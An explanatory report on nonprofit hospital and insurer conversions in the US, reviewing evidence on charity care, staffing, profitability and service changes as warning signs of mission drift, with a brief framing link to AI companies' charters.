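# Early warning signs of mission drift: what nonprofit hospital and insurer conversions show, and what can be measured at AI organisations

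## What is a nonprofit conversion, and what counts as mission drift?

A nonprofit conversion moves a nonprofit organisation's business into for-profit ownership. Most of the evidence about conversions comes from American health care, where hospitals, insurers and health maintenance organisations (HMOs, which sell prepaid care from a chosen set of doctors and hospitals) converted in large numbers in the 1980s and 1990s. *For-Profit Conversions* (Needleman, 1999) counted 270 nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit between 1980 and 1995. *Conversion Issues Prompt Increased State Oversight* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, counted more than 60 in 1996 alone, though converts remained a small minority of some 5,000 nonprofit hospitals. The change was much larger among HMOs, where the nonprofit share fell from 82% in 1981 to 26% in 1998, according to Consumer Reports' *Considering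 Causes* (2013), partly because new for-profit firms entered the market. Fourteen Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, regional insurers that began as community institutions, had also converted by the time of Beaulieu's *An Economic Analysis of Health Plan Conversions* (2004).

Critics of these deals feared mission drift, meaning a lasting shift of an organisation's resources or decisions away from its stated public purpose. The same concern now applies to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have charters that commit them to a public benefit, and both have raised money from investors who expect a return. These two companies are too few and too young to show what usually happens to such commitments. Health conversions provide the largest record of public-purpose organisations taking on investors, with accounts from before and after the change and similar organisations that stayed nonprofit for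 comparison. How far the experience of hospitals applies to AI companies is a separate question.

### What a nonprofit may do with its surplus

A nonprofit may make a profit, and many do. *For-Profit Hospitals Have Thrived Because of Generous Public Reimbursement Schemes* explains that a nonprofit hospital must put any surplus towards its own purposes and may not distribute it to the people who control the hospital, whereas the owners of a for-profit hospital can claim whatever remains after the bills are paid. A nonprofit hospital can spend its surplus on a new wing, free care or reserves, but it cannot pay a dividend. Because a share of stock is mostly a claim on future dividends, it cannot sell stock either, so it must borrow, save or ask for donations when it needs a large sum.

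The standard explanation for why anyone would start a business under such a rule, from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, is that customers who cannot judge what they are buying prefer a seller they can trust because no owner gains by cheating them. Medical care seems to fit this explanation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) disputes it, noting that dental practices are mostly for-profit even though patients know little about dentistry, and puts more weight on purpose itself as a reason for choosing the nonprofit form.

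Needleman concludes that access to capital has shaped the balance between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals in America for a century, which is a more mundane explanation than either theory. The earliest hospitals, beginning with Pennsylvania Hospital in 1752, were charities for the poor, because anyone with money could get equally good care at home. Anaesthesia and antisepsis changed that after about 1870. Doctors opened hospitals for paying patients, and by 1910 for-profits were just over half of the country's 4,359 hospitals. Many of them failed in the Depression, while nonprofits could still raise donations and, after the Second World War, collect federal construction grants.

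Hospitals also created the first Blue Cross plans, in the 1930s, so that patients would have a way to pay. State legislatures gave the plans tax exemptions and expected them to act as insurers of last resort. The plans did this by charging sick and healthy customers the same price (community rating) and by holding open enrolment periods, when anybody could buy a policy. The origin of nonprofit HMOs had more to do with law. Some states prohibited for-profit plans, and because organised medicine opposed HMOs, labour unions and community groups often sponsored them.

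### Why so many converted

Federal grants and loans under a 1973 law had gone mainly to nonprofit HMOs. President Reagan ended them in 1981, according to Needleman (Consumer Reports gives 1983), and HMOs that wanted to expand turned to the stock market.

The Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, known as the Blues, had been losing ground for longer. From the 1950s, commercial insurers drew away the healthier groups, for whom a community rate was a bad deal. California Healthline's *Blue Cross/Blue Shield* reported that enrolment fell from 87 million in 1980 to 66 million by the mid-1990s. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 replaced the plans' federal tax exemption with a special deduction. For-profit insurers had lobbied for the change, arguing that the Blues no longer gave the public enough to justify the exemption. It is hard to say how much the tax change contributed to conversions, because until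 June 1994 the national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which controls the trademarks, licensed them only to nonprofits. When it dropped that rule, it cited the plans' need for capital and its own research finding that most consumers either did not know the difference between nonprofit and for-profit insurers or did not care.

Hospitals came under pressure from 1983, when Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began to pay a fixed price per diagnosis instead of reimbursing costs. Private insurers also started bargaining hard. Sloan (2002), in *Hospital Ownership Conversions*, reviews case studies of sixteen hospitals that changed owners between 1993 and 1996, not all of them from nonprofit to for-profit. All but one reported current or expected financial stress, and nearly all said they could not compete for managed-care contracts. Hospitals rarely changed hands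 because their leaders wanted a different mission.

Buyers had reasons too, including a financial one. Needleman reports that for-profit chains paid about eight times a hospital's annual earnings, while their own shares traded at 20 to 21 times earnings. A chain that paid $80 million for a hospital earning $10 million a year could therefore hope to add around $200 million to its market value, as long as investors kept believing in its growth.

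Did the nonprofits really need the capital? Some clearly did, since the alternative for a failing hospital was often closure. The case is weaker for the large insurers. Kaiser Permanente, the biggest nonprofit HMO, considered converting and decided it had enough capital without doing so. Beaulieu examined CareFirst, a Blues company in Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., that applied to convert in 2002, and found that its need for capital came largely from its own plan to grow by acquisition. (She did the analysis for an advocacy group taking part in the proceedings, which is worth knowing, but the distinction between capital to survive and capital to expand is a good one whoever draws it.)

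### The forms a conversion takes

The law professor Darryll Jones explains in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024) that a charity must remain a charity or cease to exist, and that what people call a conversion is a sale of some or all of its assets. The charity's business moves to investors in one of three ways.

Hospitals most often convert through a sale to a company, or through a long lease that has much the same effect. The buyer typically pays off the hospital's debts, and the remaining money endows a grant-making charity, usually called a conversion foundation. Consumer Reports' *White Knights* (2013) put the total held by about 100 such foundations at nearly $13 billion.

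In a merger, the nonprofit's business combines with that of another company. Blues plans often intended to merge when they converted, first becoming stock companies and then joining a larger insurer. CareFirst named WellPoint as its intended acquirer in its conversion application.

The remaining route is to move the business into a for-profit subsidiary while the parent stays nonprofit. Some Blues plans did this before 1994 to get around the Association's rule, and it is the hardest kind of conversion to spot. The IRS issue paper *Conversion of Nonprofit Organizations* (2008), which has no legal force, notes that states often recognised such moves as conversions only long after they were complete. Hospital joint ventures could work in a similar way. If the for-profit partner managed the venture, the nonprofit kept a stake on paper but gave up control.

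### Charitable assets stay charitable

Whatever route a conversion takes, a charity's directors legally hold its property in trust. They manage the property, but neither they nor the executives or donors own it. If the directors sell a hospital, the proceeds are also charitable property.

The charity must receive fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on. Early regulators were bad at enforcing this. When the California HMO PacifiCare converted in 1984, they accepted a valuation of $360,000, and less than a year later the new company had a market value of $45 million, according to Consumer Reports. A later rise in value does not by itself prove that the first price was wrong, since fresh capital and better management can make a business worth more, but they are unlikely to explain a 125-fold rise within a year.

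The danger is greatest when the people selling the nonprofit are also buying it. At HealthNet, another California HMO, 33 executives paid $1.5 million in 1992 for a fifth of the company, and by April 1996 their shares were worth about $315 million. Jones proposes handing the negotiation to substitute trustees with no financial interest in the result.

Converting Blues plans found subtler ways to reduce what they owed. Some told state attorneys general, who oversee charities, that they had never been charities or had stopped being charities years earlier. Others proposed to hand over only the surplus they had built up over the years. This is generally less than fair market value, which also includes what a buyer would pay for the customers, the name and future earnings.

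A fair price preserves the value of a charity's assets, while the doctrine of cy pres (from a Norman French phrase for "as near as possible") limits what they can be used for. Chan Loui, writing in 2025 about OpenAI's plans to restructure, explains that a charity may change its purpose only if the old one has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. A court must authorise the change, with the attorney general taking part, and the assets must go to purposes reasonably close to the original. Her objection to OpenAI's plan at the time shows why a fair price may not be enough. If a charity exists to control how something is built, a large endowment for other good causes does not fulfil its purpose.

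### Charity care, bad debt and community benefit

Researchers usually assess whether a hospital has kept its mission by measuring its care for people who cannot pay. Charity care is care given with no expectation of payment. Bad debt is unpaid bills that the hospital expected to collect. Uncompensated care is the sum of the two. Researchers often prefer this total because, as Needleman notes, hospitals are inconsistent about which unpaid bills they count as charity care and which as bad debt.

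Suppose, for example, that a hospital spends $200 million a year and reports $4 million of charity care and $6 million of bad debt. The next year the same patients leave the same bills unpaid, but the billing office starts checking incomes and finds that $3 million of the bad debt is owed by people who qualified for free care all along.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Charity care | $4 million (2% of spending) | $7 million (3.5%) |
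| Bad debt | $6 million (3%) | $3 million (1.5%) |
| Uncompensated care | $10 million (5%) | $10 million (5%) |

Reported charity care has risen by 75% without anyone receiving extra treatment, though some patients may no longer get calls from debt collectors. The total is also an imperfect measure, because it counts a well-off patient who ignores a bill the same way as a patient who cannot pay.

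Tax law uses a wider category, community benefit. In 1956 the IRS required tax-exempt hospitals to provide free or below-cost care within their financial means. In 1969, after Medicare and Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) had begun to pay for the care of many poor and old people, the IRS accepted promoting health as a charitable purpose in itself, as *Nonprofit Hospital Community Benefit in the U.S* recounts. Nonprofit hospitals now report a community benefit total that includes charity care, losses on Medicaid patients, research, training for health workers and community programmes. There is no federal minimum. A hospital could cut its free care, spend the savings on research, and report the same total.

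The Catholic Hospital Association has a narrower notion, which Needleman adopts, called "specific community benefits". These are programmes that lose money and that a hospital would close if it decided on financial grounds alone, which is closer to what people fear losing.

### Mission drift

Most scholarship on mission drift concerns hybrid organisations, which pursue a social purpose by commercial means. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, identify two accountability problems for hybrids, which must answer for both social and financial performance and to several groups with different interests. They also distinguish "differentiated" hybrids from "integrated" ones. A differentiated hybrid runs separate activities for profit and for its mission, while an integrated hybrid pursues both aims through a single activity (Wolf and Mair, *Governance in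 integrated hybrid organizations*, 2019).

The distinction affects where to look for drift. A hospital that pays for free care out of what it earns on insured patients is close to the differentiated type, so drift should appear in its accounts as money moving from one stream to the other. A Blues plan with community rating was integrated, because selling the insurance was the mission. It could drift by changing whom it insured and at what price, without moving money between budgets.

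There is less agreement on what drift is. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, define it as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image, and they argue that it can be a healthy response to a changing world. The second point is right. When nonprofit hospitals began to admit paying patients in the late nineteenth century, they departed from their founding purpose, and hardly anyone now wishes they had not. The definition is less useful for measurement, because outsiders may notice a change in conduct late or misjudge it. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, reply that theorists need to define mission before they can define drift. A charter at least provides a written starting point, and drift can then mean a lasting move of resources or decisions away from the purpose it states.

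Drift in this sense does not require conversion. William Jews, CareFirst's chief executive, told Maryland regulators in 2002 that most Blues plans had given up community rating to survive, and that Medicare and Medicaid had taken over as insurer of last resort. The plans gave up community rating while they were nonprofits. His testimony calls for some caution, because CareFirst was asking permission to convert and stood to gain by arguing that it had little mission left to lose. Medicare and Medicaid also did not cover a sick fifty-year-old who was neither poor nor disabled. Still, Beaulieu says that such a plan enjoyed a tax exemption while operating much like a for-profit.

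A hospital can convert without drifting from its mission. Sloan describes research finding that two large teaching institutions, Wesley Medical Center in Kansas and HealthOne in Colorado, kept their earlier missions after coming under for-profit ownership or joint control. Medical education also did not suffer at three other teaching hospitals sold to for-profit chains. But the sale contracts had committed specific resources to teaching and charity care, and all three hospitals were doing well financially, so these cases don't show what happens when money runs short.

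A charter can also change, so an organisation's conduct can match its current charter even when it no longer follows its earlier purpose. One Blues plan, unnamed in the IRS ruling on its taxes, amended its articles of incorporation to become a for-profit stock company before it issued any stock.

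## Did hospitals give less charity care after converting?

Public hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership gave much less uncompensated care afterwards. Nonprofit hospitals that converted gave slightly less on average, though several research teams found no change. Some hospitals were far from the average, including a few where charity care almost disappeared within a year.

The disagreement started with Young, Desai and Lukas (1997), who studied 17 nonprofit hospitals in California that investor-owned companies bought between 1980 and 1992. According to California Healthline's summary, *For-Profit Conversions*, uncompensated care was 2.75% of the hospitals' gross patient revenue (their bills at list prices) in the three years before the purchase and 2.91% in the three years after, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers warned that three years might be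 too short, because some buyers had promised to keep uncompensated care at its existing level for a fixed period.

Consumers Union's *White Knights or Trojan Horses?* (2013), first released in 1999, gives a much more negative account of the same state. Consumers Union had usable figures for five hospitals that converted between 1993 and 1998.

| Hospital | Change in charity care, first year after conversion | Change in bad debt |
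|---|---|---|
| United Western, Santa Ana | −94% | +58% |
| Good Samaritan, San Jose | −88% | +61% |
| United Western, Anaheim | −84% | −38% |
| Riverside Community | −31% | +16% |
| Pacific Hospital, Long Beach | +71% | more than +1,000% |

Consumers Union was campaigning for tougher conversion laws, and its report had no comparison group. The Los Angeles Times article *Poor Hurt by Hospital Sales, Study Suggests* called the report controversial on the day of its release. Still, a 94% fall in one year is too large to be ordinary variation, though a change in billing practice could produce it. Bad debt (last column) rose at three of the four hospitals where charity care fell, which suggests such a change. Consumers Union concluded that the new owners had begun to bill patients whom the nonprofit would have treated for free.

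If so, both accounts of California can be right. Young, Desai and Lukas measured total uncompensated care, which such a switch does not change, but patients who start getting bills may still put off their next hospital visit.

### Larger samples, mixed results

Five larger studies appeared between 1999 and 2002. Thorpe, Florence and Seiber (2000), summarised in California Healthline's *Uncompensated Care Linked to Hospital Profit Status Changes*, made the first national estimate of the change in uncompensated care. *A Statistical Analysis of the Impact of Nonprofit Hospital Conversions* (Hadley, Gray and Collins, 2001) tested a wider set of services and reviewed Young and Desai (1999) and Needleman, Lamphere and Chollet (1999). Sloan used records of individual hospital stays.

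| Study | Conversions | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Desai | 80 public and nonprofit hospitals in California, Florida and Texas | 129 non-teaching hospitals, matched on state, size and county income | Uncompensated care, prices, unprofitable services | Essentially no difference |
| Needleman, Lamphere and Chollet | Florida, 1981–1996: 15 nonprofits, with public hospitals separate | Hospitals that stayed nonprofit throughout | Uncompensated care as a percentage | Low and flat at nonprofits, a sharp fall at public hospitals |
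| Thorpe, Florence and Seiber | 431 hospitals nationwide, 1991–1998 | Each hospital's own earlier record | Uncompensated care as a share of expenses | Nonprofits from 5.3% to 4.7%, public hospitals from 5.2% to 2.5% |
| Hadley and colleagues | 105 nonprofits in 14 states, 1985–1994 | 278 nonprofits that a statistical model rated likely to convert | Medicaid discharges, emergency visits, births | No lasting difference |
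| Sloan | Hospital stays in 21 states, 1988–1996 | Hospitals that did not convert | Whether patients were uninsured or on Medicaid | No effect |

Only Thorpe and colleagues found a clear fall in uncompensated care at nonprofits that converted. Hospitals record this care at list prices, so the researchers scaled it down to cost, then divided it by each hospital's expenses. They compared each hospital with itself over time, so lasting differences between hospitals could not explain the result.

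Charity care fell by about $400,000 per hospital at the nonprofits and about $800,000 at the public hospitals. Sloan gives the public hospitals' final share as 2.7%, not 2.5%, which makes little difference. The nonprofits' cut was 0.6% of their budget, which implies a budget of about $67 million, while the public hospitals' cut implies one of around $30 million. Most of the public hospitals that converted were small and rural. Their uninsured patients may have had nowhere else nearby to go, so the cuts at these smaller hospitals probably did more harm.

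### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because Young and Desai grouped public and nonprofit hospitals together, and the average for such a group depends on the mix. *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) covers 509 conversions between 1991 and 2019, the largest sample so far, and 76% of those hospitals had been private nonprofits. If Thorpe's two estimates held for that mix, the average fall would be about 1.1 percentage points, and the public quarter of the sample would account for more than half of it. That average would overstate the risk at a typical nonprofit and greatly understate it at a county hospital.

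This makes Young and Desai's result harder to explain, since the public hospitals in their sample should have lowered the average. Perhaps 80 hospitals were too few to show a fall of a point or so.

Uncompensated care can also fall in dollars but not as a share of spending, or the reverse, without any patient losing care. Suppose a hospital spends $60 million a year, of which $3 million, or 5%, is uncompensated care. If a new owner treats the same patients at 10% lower cost, the dollar figure drops to $2.7 million but the share stays at 5%. If the owner instead opens a heart surgery unit that costs $12 million a year and keeps providing the same free care, the dollar figure stays at $3 million but the share falls to 4.2%.

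Sloan tried to replicate the fall in uncompensated care that Thorpe and colleagues reported, but found that converted hospitals were no less likely to admit uninsured or Medicaid patients. Both results could be true, because Sloan's records cover only inpatients, while Thorpe and colleagues did not separate inpatient from outpatient care. A hospital could admit the same uninsured patients as before but cut back in its clinics and emergency room. It could also collect more of what patients owed, which would reduce bad debt without anyone being turned away or treated differently before the bill came. Thorpe's figures do not distinguish between these possibilities.

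Hadley and colleagues wanted to compare converted hospitals with nonprofits that were similar in everything except the conversion, so they used a model to pick the unconverted hospitals most likely to convert. This was sensible, but in the model, hospitals with an emergency department were much less likely to convert, so the selection favoured hospitals without one. Only 32% of the comparison hospitals had an emergency department, against 72% of the converters, so the group is a poor benchmark for a study that counts emergency visits.

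The mismatch may also explain why Medicaid discharges grew about 11 percentage points a year more slowly at converters than at comparison hospitals over the five years after conversion. But the gap was already about 10 points in the three years before conversion. Hadley and colleagues found similarly slow growth at a second set of hospitals that were very unlikely to convert, which suggests that the comparison hospitals were the unusual group.

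Their other test could miss drift that happened soon after conversion. It measured changes between 1993 and 1996 regardless of when a hospital had converted, and almost 45% of the converters had changed hands in 1985 or 1986. If one of those hospitals had halved its care for the poor in 1987, its growth in the mid-1990s could still look normal. Hadley and colleagues acknowledge that ownership may affect the level of community benefit even if it has no effect on later changes. "No difference" in this test therefore means that the converters were not still drifting several years on, though they may have drifted earlier.

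It is unclear how long Young and Desai followed their hospitals. Hadley and colleagues date the conversions to 1993–1995 and describe a follow-up of three and six years, but both cannot be right because Young and Desai published their paper in 1999.

### What the hospital gave before

The studies agree more that the loss was small where hospitals had given little before converting. In Florida, the nonprofits that converted had given less uncompensated care than those that did not, and they still gave little afterwards. The 17 California hospitals fit the same pattern. Their uncompensated care was 2.75% of gross revenue, about half the 5.3% of expenses that nonprofits gave in Thorpe's national sample, and it did not fall after they converted. The two percentages are roughly comparable because scaling bills down to cost shrinks uncompensated care and the total by about the same proportion.

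The most useful finding for predicting a conversion's effect is that a hospital can cut no more charity care than it gave before the sale. Consistent with this, Hadley and colleagues saw no need for blanket restrictions on conversions, but thought regulators might still review sales of larger hospitals that treated many Medicaid and uninsured patients or ran special services.

The upper limit does not predict how much charity care a hospital will cut, however. In Thorpe's study, nonprofit and public hospitals started from almost the same level, 5.3% and 5.2% of expenses, but the public hospitals lost more than four times as much, so something other than the starting level must explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that public hospitals often treated the uninsured because a local government expected it, and a sale to a company could end that expectation immediately.

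Better evidence for this idea comes from hospitals whose charity care obligations could end without a change of owner. Under the Hill-Burton Act of 1946, nonprofit hospitals received federal construction grants and in exchange had to give free or reduced-price care to uninsured patients for 20 years. *Hospital Charity Care & The Hill-Burton Act* (Moran, 2024) examined the effects in four large states when those obligations expired. Hospitals cut charity care by 30% and admitted 14% fewer patients likely to qualify for it. Those patients went to nearby public and nonprofit hospitals, which charged them. Countywide, access to hospital care held steady, but charity care spending fell by 20%.

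Almond, Currie and Simeonova, in *Public vs. Private Provision of Charity Care?*, found a similar pattern in Florida birth records from 1989 to 2003. Private hospitals quickly reduced their charity caseloads once their obligation to provide the care expired, and even while it lasted they had selected the least risky maternity patients. A hospital that gives 5% because it has to is therefore more likely to cut charity care later than one that gives 5% because its board wants to, but their accounts will look the same until the requirement ends.

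Many nonprofit hospitals now give so little charity care that converting could not reduce it much. In 2018 they provided $2.30 of charity care for every $100 they spent, against $3.80 at for-profit hospitals and $4.10 at government hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Despite tax breaks, nonprofit hospitals not matching charity care of for-profit counterparts*. These figures don't show that conversion increases charity care, because for-profit hospitals are common in Florida and Texas, which have many uninsured residents and had not expanded Medicaid by 2018. The ranking also depends on the measure used. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (2026) reports a significantly higher share of uncompensated care at nonprofits than at for-profits.

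Charity care spending also fell at hospitals that stayed nonprofit between 2012 and 2019, while their average cash reserves rose by 68%, from $133 million to $224 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *As nonprofit hospitals' cash reserves grew, charity care spending fell*. For-profit hospitals increased their charity care over the same years. Comparing a converted hospital only with its own past would miss the decline at other nonprofits.

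### Have newer studies changed the picture?

Nonprofits usually convert after years of poor finances, so in most of the early studies a fall in free care after the sale may be a continuation of the decline that led to it. Herpfer and colleagues tried to address this problem using differences in state law. Some states require the attorney general or another agency to approve a conversion, or require a permit for major changes in ownership and investment. The researchers scored each state from 0 to 3 by how many of these hurdles it had in a given year. They used the score as an instrument, meaning something that changes a hospital's chance of converting but should not otherwise affect how it treats patients. Hospitals in states with more hurdles were less likely to convert.

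With this method they found that for-profit status reduced spending on emergency rooms, an important source of free care, and reduced the days Medicaid patients spent in hospital by 11 to 13 per bed. Emergency visits and costs rose at neighbouring nonprofits. Hadley and colleagues had looked for such a spillover in the 1990s and found no significant change in emergency visits.

The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. A one-standard-deviation rise in the likelihood of being for-profit cut emergency spending by an estimated $55,000 per bed, when the average hospital in the sample spent only about $40,000. The paper's explanation is that the estimate applies to hospitals whose conversion depended on the law, and that these were probably in serious financial trouble. The estimate may also be too large because an attorney general with the power to block a sale can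 attach conditions to it, as California's did when he required some buyers to maintain services. If such conditions lead converted hospitals in strict states to spend more on poor patients, the method will attribute that difference to ownership.

*The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared 258 public hospitals that passed into private control between 2000 and 2018 with public hospitals that did not. Private control can mean a nonprofit operator, so not all of these are conversions in the sense used here. The two groups followed similar trends before the change. Afterwards, total patients fell by 8.4% at the privatised hospitals, and Medicaid patients by nearly 15%.

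More worryingly, neighbouring hospitals did not take in the Medicaid patients whom the privatised hospitals no longer treated. The privatised hospitals had about 24% of the capacity in their local markets, so a 15% cut at those hospitals alone would reduce Medicaid care across the market by 3.6%. The actual fall was about 4%. The market-wide fall appeared only where a few hospitals dominated the market, and there it reached 12%. In a later version of the paper, Duggan and colleagues again found fewer admissions of low-income patients across whole markets.

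There is less evidence on private-equity buyers. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) compared 66 hospitals that private-equity firms bought between 2014 and 2018 with 290 matched hospitals, and found that the buyers' share of Medicaid births in the local market fell by 12%. Private-equity firms also buy hospitals that are already for-profit, so this is better evidence about the type of investor than about conversion.

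The later evidence is mixed. HealthDay reported that Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) found no change, relative to comparison hospitals, in converting hospitals' proportion of Medicaid patients or in their scores on a federal index of how many low-income patients a hospital treats.

None of these later teams measured charity care itself. They strengthened the evidence that new private owners treat fewer Medicaid patients, particularly at formerly public hospitals. It is reasonable to expect uninsured patients to fare no better, because Medicaid paid hospitals about 87 cents for each dollar of cost in 2017 and many uninsured patients pay much less, but this is an inference from Medicaid patients. The modest fall Thorpe found is still the best national estimate of how nonprofits' charity care changes after conversion, and it is more than 25 years old.

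### Charity care as a warning sign

Charity care is a more concrete measure of mission than most. It measures something the hospital promised as part of its mission. Hospitals report it to Medicare every year, and an auditor can check a sample of bills against the hospital's own rules on who qualifies.

It is slow, however, because the first figures under a new owner arrive after the first year is over, when the sale is already very hard to undo. An effect as small as 0.6% of expenses may take several years to stand out from a single hospital's ordinary variation, if it ever does. Some hospitals don't report at all, including two Californian hospitals in the Consumers Union study that had failed to file data the state required. A regulator should probably treat that failure as a warning in itself.

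Some hospitals record what could be charity care as bad debt even without a sale. Families USA's *Nonprofit Hospitals* (2026) quotes a Kaiser Health News analysis, which found that 45% of nonprofit hospital organisations routinely billed patients whose incomes were low enough to qualify for free or discounted care. The hospitals estimated that they had written off $2.7 billion in such bills, about a tenth of all nonprofit hospital bad debt. A new owner, or an existing one under pressure, has plenty of room to move patients between charity care and bad debt. Comparing the two totals would reveal most such moves.

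Charity care can fall because more people have insurance, which can look like mission drift. Garthwaite and Gross estimate that each additional uninsured person costs local hospitals about $900 a year in uncompensated care. At that rate, the $400,000 that Thorpe's average nonprofit cut after converting equals about 450 fewer uninsured people in the area, ignoring inflation between the two studies. A new local employer could cause a drop of that size, and a change in public insurance can affect thousands of hospitals at once. Stoecker, Demosthenidy and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Nonprofit Hospitals' Charitable Activities With Unreimbursed Medicaid Care*, examined 2,253 tax-exempt hospitals and found that Medicaid expansion lowered reported uncompensated care by 2% and raised reported losses on Medicaid patients by 2%. The hospitals' overall community benefit spending barely changed,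 so the fall in uncompensated care alone would have wrongly suggested drift.

The written policy on who qualifies for free care might give an earlier signal than the spending, because a change such as a lower income limit is dated and outsiders can read it before any patient is billed under it. *Comparison of US Hospital Charity Care Policies* reports how the policies of 151 hospitals changed between December 2019 and December 2021. Among nine hospitals that went through a merger or acquisition, four ended up with a stricter policy, compared with eight of the 118 others that had updated theirs. This is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because another four of the nine became more generous, and the four stricter hospitals all came from a single merger in which two hospital systems adopted one policy. The study also identified mergers from the policy documents themselves, so it would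 have missed any merger that left the policy unchanged.

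## What else changed at converted hospitals?

Converted hospitals usually became more profitable and spent less on staff, starting in the year of the conversion. Some researchers found that more patients died in the first years under new owners, while others found no change in deaths.

### Margins and staff

Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, give the clearest account of the timing of the changes. They followed 3,645 hospitals, including 133 public and nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit between 1984 and 1995, and compared each converted hospital with its own record five or more years before conversion. Operating margins, the share of revenue left after running costs, had been falling at these hospitals before they converted. Margins began to rise in the conversion year and, three or more years later, were 6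 percentage points above that earlier baseline, so the new owners did more than reverse the recent decline.

Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) found a smaller gain in later conversions. They compared 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not, over the two years before and the two years after conversion (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*). Total margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 at the others. The converted hospitals had started with lower margins (The Incidental Economist, *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*), so part of the gain may have been a rebound that would have happened anyway. The researchers did not find that Medicare was paying more, and suspected that the new owners had either cut costs or won better prices from private insurers.

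Herpfer and colleagues are more sceptical about profits. They used state conversion laws to separate the effect of conversion from the decline that often came before it. In the July 2024 version of their paper, converted hospitals spent less on buildings and payroll, but their overall profitability did not rise significantly. They had begun paying taxes and had lost donations and grants. This result may be compatible with the 6-point gain that Picone and colleagues found, because operating margins usually leave out gifts and income tax. It is harder to reconcile with the findings of Joynt, Orav and Jha, who used total margins.

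Most of the savings came from staff. Picone and colleagues found that the wage bill dropped sharply in the conversion year, far more than the number of employees did, which suggests that the hospitals lost their more skilled and better-paid people first. The number of employees was lowest one to two years after conversion. The wage bill and the number of employees then partly recovered. After changing hands, all but one of the hospitals in Sloan's sixteen case studies improved their finances by cutting staff, buying supplies more cheaply and combining services across a network.

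The cuts at privatised public hospitals lasted longer. Duggan and colleagues studied 258 hospitals that passed to private operators between 2000 and 2018, and found that staff per patient fell by 8% and stayed lower for at least five years. The average hospital lost about 70 jobs, or 13.5% of its workforce, and a little under half of those losses occurred because it was treating fewer patients. The number of nurses per patient did not fall. More than 90% of the fall in staff per patient was in a mixed group that includes technicians, accountants and administrators. Some of those cuts may have been sensible, since public hospitals often have less freedom to reorganise.

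It is unclear whether the profit motive caused these cuts. Only 28% of the privatisations went to for-profit operators, and these did not cut more staff than nonprofit operators did, although the estimates are imprecise. The degree of control seems to have mattered more, because operators that bought the hospital or took a long lease cut about twice as many staff as those with a management contract. But Picone and colleagues found that employment rose at hospitals that moved from for-profit to public or nonprofit ownership, which suggests that the profit motive did play a part. A new owner of any kind may cut staff at a struggling hospital, so a regulator cannot tell from a fall in staffing alone why the owner is saving money.

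Nurses' reports could help distinguish efficiency from harm. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said their staffing was unsafe, against 54% at nonprofits. This compares ownership types at one point in time, so it doesn't show that conversion raises the figure. A hospital could, however, run the same survey before and after a sale.

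### Which services grew and which shrank

Some services lose money at almost every hospital that offers them. The legal scholar Jill Horwitz, in *Making Profits and Providing Care* (2005), found that for-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer relatively profitable services and government hospitals the most likely to offer unprofitable ones, with nonprofits often in between. These differences could arise because for-profit companies choose to operate in richer places. Conversions are a better test of whether ownership matters, because the hospital stays in the same place.

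Herpfer and colleagues found the same pattern within converted hospitals. For-profit status increased the number of intensive care beds for surgical patients, who tend to be profitable, and reduced the number for other patients, such as those with lung conditions. It also made hospitals less likely to employ social workers, who bring in no revenue but help patients avoid readmission. A one-standard-deviation rise in the likelihood of being for-profit lowered the share of hospitals offering social work by 15 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 87%. As with their estimate for emergency rooms, the direction of this effect is more credible than its size.

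Investment changed too. Compared with nonprofits, for-profit hospitals invested more in years when health-care shares were doing well, and less in counties where the number of uninsured people was growing. This is useful when looking for drift, because a budget for new buildings and equipment shows what an organisation expects to do for years afterwards.

Herpfer and colleagues think the tax code explains much of this. To keep its exemption, a nonprofit hospital is expected to run an emergency room open to everyone and to accept patients on public insurance, and both activities shrank after conversion. The explanation fits what happened when the Hill-Burton obligations expired. It also suggests that conversion would reduce these services as much at private nonprofits as at public hospitals. In the 2023 version of their paper, Herpfer and colleagues found somewhat larger effects at private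 nonprofits, but the older studies of charity care suggest larger effects at public hospitals.

Hospital boards also changed. Among the hospitals for which Herpfer and colleagues had board data, conversion was associated with a 27-percentage-point rise in the chance that at least one director had a business or law degree, and a 38-point fall in the chance that at least one was a doctor. Outsiders can see a change of directors on the day it happens, long before they can measure a change in the number of beds. However, the researchers did not test whether boards that lost their doctors went on to cut more services than boards that kept them, so it is unclear how well the change predicts service cuts.

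### Did converted hospitals bill more?

Because Medicare pays a fixed price per diagnosis, a hospital can earn more by recording its patients as sicker than they are. Picone and colleagues expected to find this practice, called upcoding, after conversion, but Medicare's payments per stay did not rise.

Picone and colleagues found a hint of upcoding in the records. Patients' severity scores, which depend on the diagnoses the hospital records, rose after conversion, but their difficulties with everyday tasks such as bathing and walking, recorded in a separate survey before admission, did not. The comparison is clever because the hospital has no control over the survey answers. Picone and colleagues suggest that Medicare may have responded to upcoding by lowering its prices, which would explain why payments stayed flat.

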